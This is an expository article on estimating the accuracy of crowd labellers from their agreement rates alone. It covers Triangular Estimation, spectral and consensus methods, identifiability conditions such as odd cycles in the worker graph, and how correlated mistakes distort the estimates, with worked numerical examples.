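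The buyer has to choose the groups without knowing who the good workers are. Joglekar and colleagues suggest trying every possible division when the crowd is small and keeping the one that gives the narrowest confidence interval. For larger crowds, they propose making rough estimates from an even split, then dropping the peers who look worst. They also describe a greedy search that starts with one random peer in each group. It considers the remaining peers one at a time for the weaker group and adds a peer only if the estimate becomes more precise.

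### Triangular Estimation

In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, Bonald and Combes (2016) avoid pooling. Their algorithm, Triangular Estimation, applies the three-worker formula unchanged to each worker and two chosen partners. To evaluate worker k, it picks the pair of other workers whose correlation is furthest from zero. They call this the most informative pair.

The choice of the other two workers matters because the formula divides by their pair correlation. Suppose the buyer measures their agreement rate one percentage point too low and gets all the other rates right. With workers 2 and 3, the measured rate is 0.61 instead of 0.62, and worker 1's estimated accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.92. With workers 3 and 4, the measured rate is 0.53 instead of 0.54, and the estimate rises from 0.90 to 0.96. The effect is larger because workers 3 and 4 agree only slightly more often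 than chance, so an error of one percentage point lowers their pair correlation by a quarter.

The algorithm picks workers 2 and 3 to evaluate worker 1, and workers 1 and 3 to evaluate worker 2. For workers 3 and 4 it picks workers 1 and 2, the pair with the highest correlation.

The formula gives the square of a reliability, so it can't distinguish a worker who is right 90% of the time from one who is wrong 90% of the time. Joglekar and colleagues rule out the second kind by assumption. Triangular Estimation allows some workers to be mostly wrong, as long as the reliabilities of the whole crowd add up to more than zero, and works out the signs in a separate step. It relies on the identity

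θₖS = θₖ² + (sum of worker k's correlations with all the others)

The buyer can calculate the right-hand side, which has the same sign as θₖ because S is positive. But for a worker close to guessing, the right-hand side is close to zero, and noise could easily reverse its sign. The algorithm therefore uses the identity only once, for the worker with the largest absolute value. Every other worker gets the same sign as this reference worker if the two agree more than half the time, and the opposite sign if they agree less than half the time.

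Suppose worker 4 had an accuracy of 0.4 instead of 0.6, perhaps after mixing up the two bird species. Worker 4's reliability would be −0.2, and the correlations with workers 1 and 2 would be −0.16 and −0.12. Dividing the product of these by 0.48, the correlation between workers 1 and 2, gives 0.04. The square root is 0.2, so the size of worker 4's reliability is unchanged. For worker 1, the right-hand side of the identity is 0.64 + 0.48 + 0.32 − 0.16 = 1.28, the largest value in the crew, so worker 1's reliability gets a positive sign. Worker 4 agrees with worker 1 on 42% of items, which is less than half, so worker 4's reliability gets a negative sign. The buyer learns that worker 4 is right 40% of the time and can reverse their answers.

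Triangular Estimation can also run on a stream of labels, but it needs more memory than the agreement-based algorithm. For each pair of workers, it stores the number of items both have labelled and the number of matches minus the number of mismatches. For 200 workers, that means storing figures for 19,900 pairs instead of 200 agreement rates. But it doesn't require knowing how often workers answer, because it divides by the number of items each pair has in common. It also doesn't need repeated rounds of guessing. Bonald and Combes suggest that its estimates could be a better starting point for the likelihood method. *Spectral Methods meet EM* uses a related calculation for this purpose.

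### Using the whole table of agreements

Triangular Estimation uses only three correlations to find the size of each worker's reliability. When many workers have labelled the same items, this step leaves most of the correlation table unused, although every entry carries some information. Spectral methods fit all the entries at once.

If the buyer could see all the products of reliabilities in the crew of four, the table would look like this:

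| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | (0.64) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Worker 2 | 0.48 | (0.36) | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Worker 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | (0.16) | 0.08 |
| Worker 4 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | (0.04) |

Each row is a multiple of every other row. For example, row 2 is three quarters of row 1. Such a table has rank one, and each entry here is the product of two numbers from a single list: 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A spectral method finds the list whose products come closest to the observed table. This list is a scaled version of the table's top eigenvector, which standard software can compute quickly even for large tables.

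*Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings* (Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) develops the approach for workers who choose which items to label and how many. Some pairs of workers then share many items and others share few or none, so a raw count of matches would mostly reflect how many items they label. One of the paper's algorithms fits a list of numbers, one per worker, to the table of matches minus mismatches. It fits a second list to the table of items in common, then divides each worker's number in the first list by their number in the second. The other algorithm divides the first table by the second before fitting. Both algorithms need workers to be well connected through shared items. If the crowd splits into groups that label different items, the tables give little information about how one group compares with another.

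The buyer can't observe the diagonal entries, shown in brackets. A worker always agrees with themselves, so the observed table has 1s there instead. In the crew of four, if everyone labels every item, fitting a list to the table with these 1s gives accuracies of about 0.91, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.68. Three of these are too high by eight points or more, and labelling more items would not help. In a crowd of forty, the diagonal is a much smaller part of the table, and the estimates come within one percentage point of the truth. Dalvi and colleagues' error bound likewise contains a term that shrinks only when each item gets more labels. Their method therefore suits large crowds, as does Liu and Chen's shortcut, though the two err differently on the crew of four.

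One remedy is to treat the diagonal as missing and solve for it. The program can replace the 1s with the squares of its first estimates, fit the list again, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. For the crew of four, this converges slowly to the exact reliabilities. *Entry-Specific Matrix Estimation under Arbitrary Sampling Patterns* (2024) treats estimating workers' competence as one case of filling gaps in a rank-one table. It starts from the table of workers and items instead of the table of pairs. If "yes" is +1 and "no" is −1, a worker's expected answer to an item is the worker's reliability times the true answer, so the table of expected answers is also rank one.

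The workers can also be automatic labelling methods. *Vector Prism* (2025), a paper on animating vector graphics, uses the same factorisation to estimate each method's reliability from its agreement with the others. It proves that a vote weighted by these reliabilities is better than a simple majority vote.

### The same idea in anthropology

Anthropologists derived this factorisation long before crowd-labelling marketplaces existed. An ethnographer who asks villagers which plants cure a fever knows neither the accepted answers nor which villagers are well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a model that estimates both from the informants' answers, and it became the basis of cultural consensus theory. The original model handled true-false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions.

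The theory describes each informant by a "cultural competence", the share of the answers they know, and assumes that they guess the rest. On true-false questions, someone who knows 80% of the answers will guess half of the remaining 20% correctly, and so will be right 90% of the time. Competence is therefore the same quantity as reliability, θ = 2p − 1. After a correction for guessing, the agreement between two informants equals the product of their competences, so the analyst can recover the individual values by factoring the table of agreements. The usual procedure treats the table's diagonal as unknown, which avoids the distortion that the 1s there would cause.

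*Culture as Consensus* reports that the method gives good results with as few as four informants when they are familiar with the subject. Well-informed people agree far more often than chance, so every correlation in the table is large and easy to measure. The crew of four would be much harder to evaluate because two of its members are weak.

The main difference from crowd labelling is what counts as a right answer. The ethnographer wants to know what the group believes, so a belief that nearly everyone shares is correct by definition, even if the plant doesn't cure fevers. Before trusting the estimates, analysts check that the table is close to rank one. If a second pattern explains much of the agreement, the informants may belong to two subcultures with different answers, and a single competence score for each person would make little sense. A buyer of labels could run the same check, but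 would still have to ask whether the shared answers are true.

### Average distance from the other workers

Agreement is hard to define when the answers are not simple categories. Two workers who estimate a price or outline a tumour will almost never give identical answers, even if both are very good. *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2019; later published as *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery*) replaces agreement with the average distance between a worker's answers and everyone else's, called the worker's disparity. The paper shows that disparity tends to rise with the worker's "fault", meaning the expected distance of their answers from the truth.

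They call this the Anna Karenina principle, after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. Good workers are all close to the truth and therefore close to one another, while bad workers miss it in different directions. If the workers' errors have no common direction and distance is measured by squared differences, a worker's expected disparity is their own fault plus the crowd's average fault. The buyer can therefore estimate a worker's fault by subtracting an estimate of the crowd's average fault from the worker's disparity.

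For yes/no questions, distance is the share of items on which two workers disagree, and fault is the error rate. There is only one wrong answer to give, so bad workers do resemble one another to some extent. Under the one-coin model, if the average error rate is μ and worker i's error rate is eᵢ, the expected disparity is

μ + (1 − 2μ)eᵢ

This is Liu and Chen's line, written in terms of errors instead of correct answers. It still requires a value for μ, and Meir and colleagues' simple estimate is half the average disagreement between pairs. For the crew of four this is 0.19, while the true average error rate is 0.25. The resulting accuracies are about 0.76, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.60, so the method ranks the workers correctly but greatly understates the best workers' accuracy.

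Meir and colleagues know that this estimate of μ is too low for yes/no questions, and they also give one that approaches the right value as the data grow, using the same quadratic equation as for a crowd's average accuracy. They still recommend the simpler estimate because it makes the gap between good and bad workers look smaller, so no one gets an extreme weight in the final vote. That is reasonable if the buyer only wants better labels. But a buyer who wants to pay or dismiss people according to their accuracy needs a better estimate than 0.76 for someone who is right 90% of the time.

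The guarantee is much weaker if the workers' errors may share a direction. When disparity is measured with squared differences, a worker whose fault is more than nine times the average will have a higher expected disparity than any worker whose fault is below average. Meir and colleagues show that no smaller ratio would always be enough. For yes/no labels, the error rate can't exceed 100%, so this result applies only if the average error rate is below one in nine.

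Meir and colleagues also propose an iterative version that gives more weight to partners who seem accurate. A worker's distance from a perfect partner would equal the worker's own fault, so the estimate improves as the weight shifts towards better partners. They prove that this holds in their model for questions with a fixed set of answers, once there are enough questions. The buyer still has to identify the better partners from the first round of distances, so later rounds can go wrong if a large group of workers give similar answers for some reason other than being right.

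## When do the agreement rates fit only one set of accuracies?

A set of accuracies that reproduces the agreement rates is useful only if no other set also reproduces them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. If the accuracies are not identifiable, labelling more items will not determine them. To separate this problem from sampling error, suppose that the buyer knows every agreement rate exactly.

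### The mirror image

One ambiguity is always present, because replacing every worker's accuracy p with 1 − p leaves all the agreement rates the same. The replacement changes the sign of every reliability, but each pair correlation is the product of two reliabilities, so the two sign changes cancel. The crew of four, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, agrees exactly as often as a crew with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

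The labels contain no other information that distinguishes the two crews. Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* that flipping every true answer and swapping each worker's accuracy with their error rate leaves the probability of any set of labels unchanged. If most of a crew calls a bird a grosbeak, the bird could be a grosbeak labelled by a good crew or a bunting labelled by a crew that is usually wrong.

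The buyer therefore needs a fact from outside the labels, such as which species is rarer. Suppose all workers are equally accurate, any two of them agree on 68% of the photographs, and each labels 23% of the photographs as buntings. Either they are right 80% of the time and 5% of the photographs show buntings, or they are right 20% of the time and 95% of the photographs show buntings. A buyer who knows that buntings are the rarer species can rule out the second explanation.

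Researchers usually make an assumption about the crowd instead. Joglekar and colleagues require every worker to be better than chance, while Triangular Estimation requires only that the workers' average accuracy be above 50%. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014), which deals with classification programs, assumes that more than half of them are better than chance.

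The last two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose worker 1 agrees with each of workers 2 and 3 on 41% of items, and workers 2 and 3 agree with each other on 52%. Accuracies of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40 fit these rates, and so do 0.05, 0.60 and 0.60. The average accuracy is above one half only in the first set, but most of the workers are better than chance only in the second.

Choosing the wrong mirror image can make almost every final label wrong. Ma and colleagues simulated crowds that mixed very good workers with workers who were nearly always wrong, so the reliabilities were not guaranteed to add up to more than zero. Using the true accuracies would have mislabelled 0.4% of the items. Using estimated accuracies gave an average error of 60% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Six runs with almost every label wrong and four with almost every label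 right would produce these figures.

### Why two informative workers are not enough

Even if we rule out the mirror image, two workers have only one agreement rate between them, and it gives only the product of their reliabilities. If they match on 68% of items, the product is 0.36, and many pairs of accuracies fit:

| Accuracy of worker 1 | Accuracy of worker 2 | Reliabilities | Agreement rate |
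|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 × 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.80 × 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 × 0.36 | 0.68 |

Adding workers who guess does not help, because they agree with every other worker half the time, however accurate that worker is. Bonald and Combes show that if only two workers are informative and the two answers are equally common, the probability of every possible set of labels depends on the two workers' reliabilities only through their product. Using other statistics of the labels, besides agreement rates, therefore cannot determine the two reliabilities individually either.

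If one answer is more common, how often each worker says yes provides information that the agreement rates don't. Suppose 5% of the photographs show buntings. A worker with an accuracy of 0.9 says yes to 14% of all the photographs, and a worker with an accuracy of 0.725 says yes to about 30%. Under the one-coin model, the distance of each figure from 50% is proportional to the worker's reliability, so the two distances give the ratio of the reliabilities. The agreement rate gives their product, and the ratio and product together determine both reliabilities. But the calculation fails if either worker is biased towards one answer, as many real workers probably are.

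A third worker makes it possible to calculate the missing ratio, θ₁/θ₂, from agreement alone. Dividing C₁₃ by C₂₃ gives this ratio because the third worker's reliability cancels. The ratio is 1 for the first row of the table, 1.78 for the second and 2.78 for the third. The third worker doesn't have to be accurate, but their reliability can't be zero.

Bonald and Combes prove more generally that if at least three workers have nonzero reliability and the reliabilities add up to more than zero, only one set of accuracies fits all the pairwise agreement rates. For any worker k, at least two of the others have nonzero reliability, so the correlation between those two is not zero and the three-worker formula gives the size of θₖ. The positive sum then determines the signs.

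### When the buyer knows only each worker's average agreement

Some methods use only each worker's agreement rate with a random partner. With three workers, these averages are enough to recover the agreement rate of every pair. In the crew, the correlations of workers 1, 2 and 3 with their two partners add up to 0.80, 0.72 and 0.56 respectively. Half the total of these sums is 1.04, and subtracting worker 3's sum leaves 0.48, the correlation between workers 1 and 2. The same step gives the other two correlations. With four workers, the buyer has four averages in place of six pair rates, and can no longer work out how often each pair agreed.

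Liu and Chen found it hard to tell whether the resulting quadratic equations have a unique solution. They add in a footnote that the problem deserves further study and that they do not claim it is impossible. The answer was already known in many cases. For the agreement-based algorithm, Bonald and Combes assume that the average error rate is below 1/2 − 1/n for a crowd of n workers, so the average accuracy must be above 75% in a crowd of four, 60% in a crowd of ten and 52.5% in a crowd of forty.

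This condition holds exactly when the sum of the reliabilities, S, is greater than 2. Worker i's quadratic has the roots θᵢ and S − θᵢ. When S is greater than 2, the second root is above 1, so the smaller root is correct for every worker.

It remains to show that only one value of S works. Let Dᵢ be the difference between worker i's two roots, which equals √(S² − cᵢ), where cᵢ = 4(n − 1)(2qᵢ − 1) is a number the buyer knows. The smaller root is (S − Dᵢ)/2. If the n smaller roots add up to S, the differences must add up to (n − 2)S, or

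(D₁ + … + Dₙ)²/(n − 2)² = S²

Bonald and Combes compare how fast the two sides grow as S² increases. The right-hand side grows by one for each unit of S². The left-hand side grows at a rate of (sum of the Dᵢ) × (sum of the 1/Dᵢ)/(n − 2)². For any positive Dᵢ, the product of the two sums is at least n², so the rate is at least n²/(n − 2)², which is always more than 1 (for four workers, it is 4). The left-hand side therefore always grows faster than the right, so the two sides can be equal at no more than one value of S².

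The paper gives two examples to show why some such condition is necessary. If one worker is perfect and the rest guess, every agreement rate is one half, so nobody can tell which worker is perfect. The average error rate is then 1/2 − 1/(2n), which is too high to meet the condition. If two workers are perfect and the rest guess, the average is exactly 1/2 − 1/n, and estimation becomes possible because the two perfect workers always agree.

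### Removing the limit on the average error rate

The condition is sufficient, but it excludes many ordinary crowds, such as four workers who are each right 70% of the time. If there are at least three workers and all are better than chance, their random-partner rates fit exactly one set of better-than-chance accuracies, however small S is.

To prove this, we can adapt an argument that Ma and colleagues use on a similar set of equations. Suppose two sets of positive reliabilities, s₁, …, sₙ and x₁, …, xₙ, give the same rates, and let uᵢ = xᵢ/sᵢ. For every worker i, the terms

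sᵢsⱼ(uᵢuⱼ − 1)

must then add up to zero over all the other workers j. Let A be the worker with the largest ratio u and B the worker with the smallest.

If the product of A's and B's ratios is greater than 1, every term in A's equation is positive, so the terms can't add up to zero. If the product is less than 1, every term in B's equation is negative, so those terms can't add up to zero either. The product must therefore be 1. No term in A's equation is then negative, so all of them must be zero, and everyone except A has the same ratio as B. By the same reasoning, everyone except B has the same ratio as A. Any third worker has the same ratio as both A and B, so A and B have equal ratios. As their product is 1, every ratio is 1 and the two sets are identical. With only two workers, A and B can have different ratios, such as 1.25 and 0.8.

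The quadratics lead to the same conclusion by a longer route, but they also show how to find the solution. Positive numbers that add up to S can't include two that are greater than S/2. At most one worker, k, can therefore have the larger root, and this happens only when k's reliability exceeds everyone else's combined. Write t for 1/S². If all the workers have the smaller root, dividing the condition on the differences by S gives

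√(1 − c₁t) + … + √(1 − cₙt) = n − 2

Every cᵢ is positive, so the left-hand side falls steadily as t grows and can equal n − 2 only once. If worker k has the larger root instead, the sign of k's term changes:

(sum of √(1 − cᵢt) over everyone except k) − √(1 − cₖt) = n − 2

Worker k must be the one with the highest agreement rate, and so the largest c. At t = 0 the left-hand side is (n − 1) − 1 = n − 2, so the equation holds, but this solution is useless because it makes S infinite. As t grows, the left-hand side falls at first, because cₖ is less than the sum of the other c's. It may rise later, because k's term shrinks faster and faster, but once it rises it can't fall again.

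Both equations are defined only up to t = 1/cₖ, because worker k's roots are not real beyond it. At t = 1/cₖ, k's term is zero, so the two left-hand sides are equal. There is one solution in every case, and this common value determines which equation gives it. If the value is below n − 2, the all-smaller equation gives the solution, because its left-hand side has fallen past n − 2 while the left-hand side of worker k's equation has not climbed back to it. If the value is above n − 2, worker k's equation gives the solution, because its left-hand side has climbed back past n − 2 while the left-hand side of the all-smaller equation has not fallen to it. If the value is exactly n − 2, both equations give the same solution, in which worker k's two roots coincide.

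Consider four workers with accuracies of 0.95, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55. Their reliabilities are 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so S is 1.3, and the first worker's reliability is more than twice that of the other three together. Their random-partner rates are 0.56, 0.52, 0.537 and 0.52. A buyer who tries different values of S gets these totals:

| Trial S | Sum if all have the smaller root | Sum if worker 1 has the larger root |
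|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
| 1.25 | 0.871 | 1.221 |
| 1.30 | 0.800 | 1.300 |
| 1.40 | 0.703 | 1.424 |

The search starts at 1.20, the lowest value for which worker 1's equation has a real solution. If the smaller root is used for every worker, the sum is always less than the trial value. The agreement-based algorithm tries only these roots, so it would find no solution and set all four accuracies to one half, even though the rates are exact. With the larger root for worker 1, the sum equals the trial value at 1.30, and all four accuracies are correct. A program can cover both cases by trying the larger root for the worker with the highest rate whenever the search with only smaller roots fails.

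### Why a positive sum is not enough for averages

Requiring the reliabilities to add up to more than zero was enough to single out one set of accuracies from pair rates, but it isn't enough for random-partner rates. Four workers with accuracies of 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.25 have random-partner rates of about 0.447, 0.465, 0.400 and 0.425. Accuracies of about 0.26, 0.79, 0.16 and 0.89 give the same rates, although worker 1 is now the second least accurate of the four instead of the most accurate. The reliabilities add up to 0.4 in the first set and 0.21 in the second, so requiring a positive sum doesn't rule out either one.

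The agreement rates for individual pairs would distinguish the two sets of accuracies. Workers 1 and 2 agree on 78% of items if the first set is correct and on about 36% if the second is. Averaging each worker's rates over partners removes this information.

A buyer can rule out this problem by checking that every worker's random-partner rate is above one half, assuming only that the crowd's average accuracy is above 50%. When a worker's rate is above one half, the product of θᵢ and S − θᵢ is positive, so the two have the same sign. They add up to S, which is positive because average accuracy is above 50%, so both are positive. Every worker is therefore better than chance, and the solution is unique. The example doesn't meet this condition because all four of its rates are below one half.

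The problem is also an example of matrix scaling. The starting table has a 1 for every pair of different workers and 0s on the diagonal. Scaling multiplies each worker's row and column by the same positive number, chosen so that the rows have prescribed totals. Here the multipliers are the reliabilities and the totals are (n − 1)(2qᵢ − 1). *A review of matrix scaling and Sinkhorn's normal form* (2016) credits Brualdi with a 1974 theorem on which totals are possible. According to the review, only one set of multipliers works if the table does not divide into separate blocks and its rows do not split into two groups with only zeros inside each group. A table with 1s for all pairs of three or more workers meets these conditions.

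Ma and colleagues reach an equivalent result with calculus. They construct a function whose lowest point satisfies the averaged equations and show that the function curves upwards in every direction, so it has only one lowest point. Their version works when a worker shares many items with one partner and few with another, provided the buyer knows how many items each pair shares. It also works when some pairs share no items, which is common in real crowds.

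### When some workers never label the same items

On a large job, most pairs of workers may have no items in common. *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2018) represents such a job as a graph, with a point for each worker and a line between any two who have labelled some of the same items. The theory assumes that workers joined by a line share an unlimited number of items, so the buyer knows their agreement rate exactly.

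Suppose the crew of four works in a ring. Workers 1 and 2 share items, as do 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1, but the pairs on the diagonals, 1 and 3 and 2 and 4, do not. The buyer has four agreement rates, 0.74, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.58, and four unknown accuracies. That looks like enough, but at least three sets of accuracies fit:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracies | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
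| Reliabilities of 1 and 3 scaled up | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Reliabilities of 1 and 3 scaled down | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The second row multiplies the true reliabilities of workers 1 and 3 by 1.25 and divides those of workers 2 and 4 by 1.25. Every line in the ring joins a worker from one pair to a worker from the other, so the product of their reliabilities doesn't change. The third row does the same with a factor of 0.6. Any factor between 0.6 and 1.25 works, so infinitely many sets fit, and worker 1 is better than worker 2 in some of them and worse in others.

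If workers 1 and 3 also label some items together, their agreement rate would be 0.66 under the first row's accuracies, 0.75 under the second's and 0.56 under the third's. This one extra rate identifies the true accuracies because workers 1, 2 and 3 now form a triangle. The three-worker formula gives their accuracies, and dividing C₁₄ by θ₁ gives worker 4's reliability.

The difference between a ring of four and a triangle is whether the number of workers in it is even or odd. Start with worker 1's unknown reliability and go round the ring of four, finding each reliability from the one before:

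θ₂ = C₁₂/θ₁
θ₃ = C₂₃/θ₂ = (C₂₃/C₁₂)θ₁
θ₄ = C₃₄/θ₃ = C₁₂C₃₄/(C₂₃θ₁)

At each step θ₁ moves between the top and the bottom of the fraction. After four steps we are back at worker 1 with θ₁ on top, and the equation says only that θ₁ equals a known number times θ₁. That number must be 1, so the buyer can test whether C₁₂C₃₄ equals C₂₃C₄₁. In the example both products are 0.0384. This is a check on the model, but it says nothing about how accurate worker 1 is. After an odd number of steps, θ₁ comes back on the bottom, and multiplying through by θ₁ gives its square. For a ring of five, the result is

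θ₁² = C₁₂C₃₄C₅₁/(C₂₃C₄₅)

The three-worker formula is the shortest case. Once the buyer knows one worker's reliability, they can work out everyone else's by following the lines of the graph. The signs of the correlations show which workers are on the same side of chance, so the only alternative to rule out is the mirror image, in which every worker is on the opposite side.

Ma and colleagues prove that if the graph is connected and suitable assumptions settle the signs, a buyer with enough items can eventually label as well as someone who knew the true accuracies if and only if the graph contains an odd cycle. Their proof of necessity doubles the reliability of alternate workers in the graph and halves the rest, which fails if a doubled reliability exceeds 1. The 2019 paper fixes the proof by using a factor small enough to keep every reliability in range.

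The formula for an odd cycle divides by some of the correlations in the cycle, so including a guesser can make the formula useless. A triangle of two good workers and one guesser has three lines, but it is no better than the two good workers on their own. So in practice the buyer needs an odd cycle of informative workers, and lines between informative workers to reach everyone else.

In a graph without odd cycles, called a bipartite graph, the workers divide into two groups and nobody shares items with a member of their own group. A buyer could easily create one by accident. If every item gets one label from the day shift and one from the night shift, the buyer can't work out either shift's accuracy from the agreement rates, however many items are labelled. The same problem arises if one supervisor double-checks everybody's work and no other workers share items. A very good supervisor with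 mediocre workers would produce the same agreement rates as a slightly weaker supervisor with slightly better workers.

Both designs are easy to repair. An odd cycle will normally form if two members of the day shift label some of the same items, or if two of the supervisor's workers do. Collecting three labels per item guarantees a triangle, provided the same three workers label enough items in common to measure their agreement. Whether the graph has an odd cycle depends only on who labels what, so the buyer can check the plan before paying for any labels.

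If the graph falls into separate parts, each part needs its own odd cycle. Ma and colleagues suggest treating the parts one at a time, but the buyer then has to rule out the mirror image in each. A positive sum for the whole crowd may not be enough. Suppose the reliabilities add up to 2 in one part and 0.9 in another, for a total of 2.9. If everyone in the second part were reversed, the total would still be positive, at 1.1. The buyer would have to assume that each part is better than chance on average, or have a few workers label items in both.

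## What happens when workers make the same mistakes?

The formulas so far assume that workers err independently. When workers tend to get the same items wrong, they agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict, so the formulas overestimate their accuracy. Labelling more items does not fix this, because it only makes the measurement of the inflated agreement rate more precise. The solution may still be unique, but it depends on the false assumption that errors are independent.

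### Covariance looks like accuracy

If workers i and j err independently, they are both right with probability pᵢpⱼ. Otherwise the true probability differs from this product, and the difference is the covariance:

Cov = P(both right) − pᵢpⱼ

It is positive when the two workers tend to be right on the same items and wrong on the same items. If each worker's accuracy stays fixed, anything that makes them right together more often must also make them wrong together more often, by the same amount. The agreement rate therefore rises by twice the covariance:

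q = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) + 2·Cov

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2q − 1 = θᵢθⱼ + 4·Cov

This equation is exact for yes/no labels, whatever causes the mistakes. The buyer can measure the left-hand side but can't tell how much of it comes from each term on the right. The matching equation and the three-worker formula both assume the second term is zero.

### Hard items, trick items and copying

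Suppose half of the photographs are so clear that every worker labels them correctly, and the other half are so blurred that everyone guesses. Each worker is right 75% of the time. Two workers agree on all the clear photographs and half of the blurred ones, which is 75% overall. From this agreement rate, the matching equation overestimates each worker's accuracy as 85%. The workers don't copy each other, and their errors are independent within each half, but are correlated overall only because they all find the same photographs hard.

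If equally good workers make the same mistakes only because they find the same items hard, the pair correlation is the average over items of their squared reliability. The method therefore returns the root mean square of the reliabilities instead of their mean. In the example, reliability is 1 on half the items and 0 on the rest, so the mean is 0.5 but the root mean square is 0.71. The more difficulty varies between items, the more the method overstates mean reliability.

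Squaring also removes the sign of the workers' reliability, so they agree equally often whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Suppose each worker has a 90% chance of labelling an ordinary photograph correctly, but one photograph in ten shows a bird that looks like the other species, and on those the chance is only 10%. Their true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Their reliability is 0.8 on the ordinary photographs and −0.8 on the misleading ones, and both square to 0.64. Workers therefore agree on 82% of each kind, which gives an estimated accuracy of 90%.

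Nothing in the labels, including the agreement rate, can reveal the trick items, because workers label a bunting that looks like a grosbeak just as they would label a real grosbeak. A crowd with 90% accuracy and a slightly different mixture of birds would produce the same labels.

Workers who copy from the same source agree more often, which makes their estimated accuracy too high. Suppose workers are right 70% of the time, but each takes half of their answers, on items chosen at random, from the same website, which is also right 70% of the time. Two workers both use the website on a quarter of the items, where they always agree. They agree on 58% of the rest, so they agree on 68.5% overall, and their estimated accuracy is 80% instead of 70%. Workers who deliberately coordinate their answers raise the estimate in the same way.

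| Cause | True accuracy | θ² | 4·Cov | Agreement rate | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the items certain, half guesses | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| One trick item in ten | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Half of answers from one website | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.685 | 0.80 |

Researchers often report the error correlation, which for two equally accurate workers is the covariance divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always make errors on the same items. In the copying example the correlation is only 0.25, but the covariance term is larger than the term that reflects accuracy.

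The covariance can also be negative. If one worker knows woodland birds and guesses at the rest, while another knows only the rest, each may be right 75% of the time. But they will agree on just half the items, and the buyer will conclude that both are guessing.

### A shared mistake can reverse a ranking

Take workers 1, 2 and 3 from the crew of four, whose pair correlations should be 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Now let workers 2 and 3 share some mistakes, so that they agree on 68% of items instead of 62% and C₂₃ rises from 0.24 to 0.36. This takes an error correlation of only 0.16. The three-worker formula gives

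θ₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.36 = 0.427
θ₂² = 0.48 × 0.36/0.32 = 0.540
θ₃² = 0.32 × 0.36/0.48 = 0.240

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Worker 2 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Worker 3 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Worker 1, the most accurate of the three, falls to second place in the estimated ranking even though worker 1's labels haven't changed. The formula for worker 1's reliability divides by C₂₃, which measures the agreement between workers 2 and 3, so the extra agreement from their shared mistakes lowers worker 1's estimate. Workers 2 and 3 appear more accurate than they are, and worker 1's disagreements with them are counted as worker 1's mistakes.

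The estimate of the crowd's average accuracy is distorted much less. With all three pairs pooled, the matching equation gives 79.4% before the change and 81.1% after, against a true mean of 80%. A little shared error between one pair may therefore matter little to a buyer checking the overall quality of the dataset, but may mislead a buyer deciding which workers to dismiss.

### What a few gold labels are worth

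Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* for "sources" of labels, which may be people or simple rules. They applied the three-worker formula to each source and two others chosen at random. They measured the dependence between two sources as their pair correlation minus the product of their reliabilities, which equals 4·Cov.

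If d pairs among m sources are dependent, some of the random trios will contain a dependent pair and produce wrong accuracy estimates. Chen and colleagues prove that this adds an error to the final labels that grows roughly in proportion to d/m and remains however many unlabelled items the buyer collects. Gold labels avoid this error because the buyer can compare each source directly with the truth. With or without gold labels, a second error remains because the program combines the votes as if the sources were independent.

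As a result, the value of a gold label depends on whether the model is right. When the sources were independent, a gold label in the simulations was worth fewer than five unlabelled items. When the model wrongly assumed independence, the number of unlabelled items that a gold label was worth kept rising as more were added, because adding more could no longer reduce the error much.

One proposed correction is to estimate a source's reliability using every possible pair of other sources, instead of a single trio, and take the median. If ten sources form five dependent pairs, each source has 36 estimates. Eight include the other source in its own dependent pair and come out too high, four use another dependent pair and come out too low, and the remaining 24 are correct, so the median is correct too. This works when fewer than half of the estimates are distorted by dependence, but not when the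 same items are hard for every source, because then every trio is affected.

A test on real data used 50,000 film reviews, each to be labelled positive or negative. The votes came from a set of rules that checked for positive or negative words. The results were scored by F1, which combines the share of "positive" labels that are correct with the share of positive reviews found. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, the method scored 64.81 when it ignored dependence and 68.12 with the median correction. The table shows the results of using a few gold labels instead, or combining them with the corrected estimates.

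| Gold labels | F1 from gold labels alone | F1 from gold labels and corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.70 | 67.06 |
| 80 | 67.65 | 68.81 |
| 120 | 68.92 | 69.64 |
| 400 | 70.81 | 71.04 |

Using 40 gold labels worked almost as well as using 40,000 unlabelled reviews and ignoring dependence. Beating the method that corrected for dependence took between 80 and 120 gold labels. These figures come from one dataset and word-matching rules, which may overlap more than people do.

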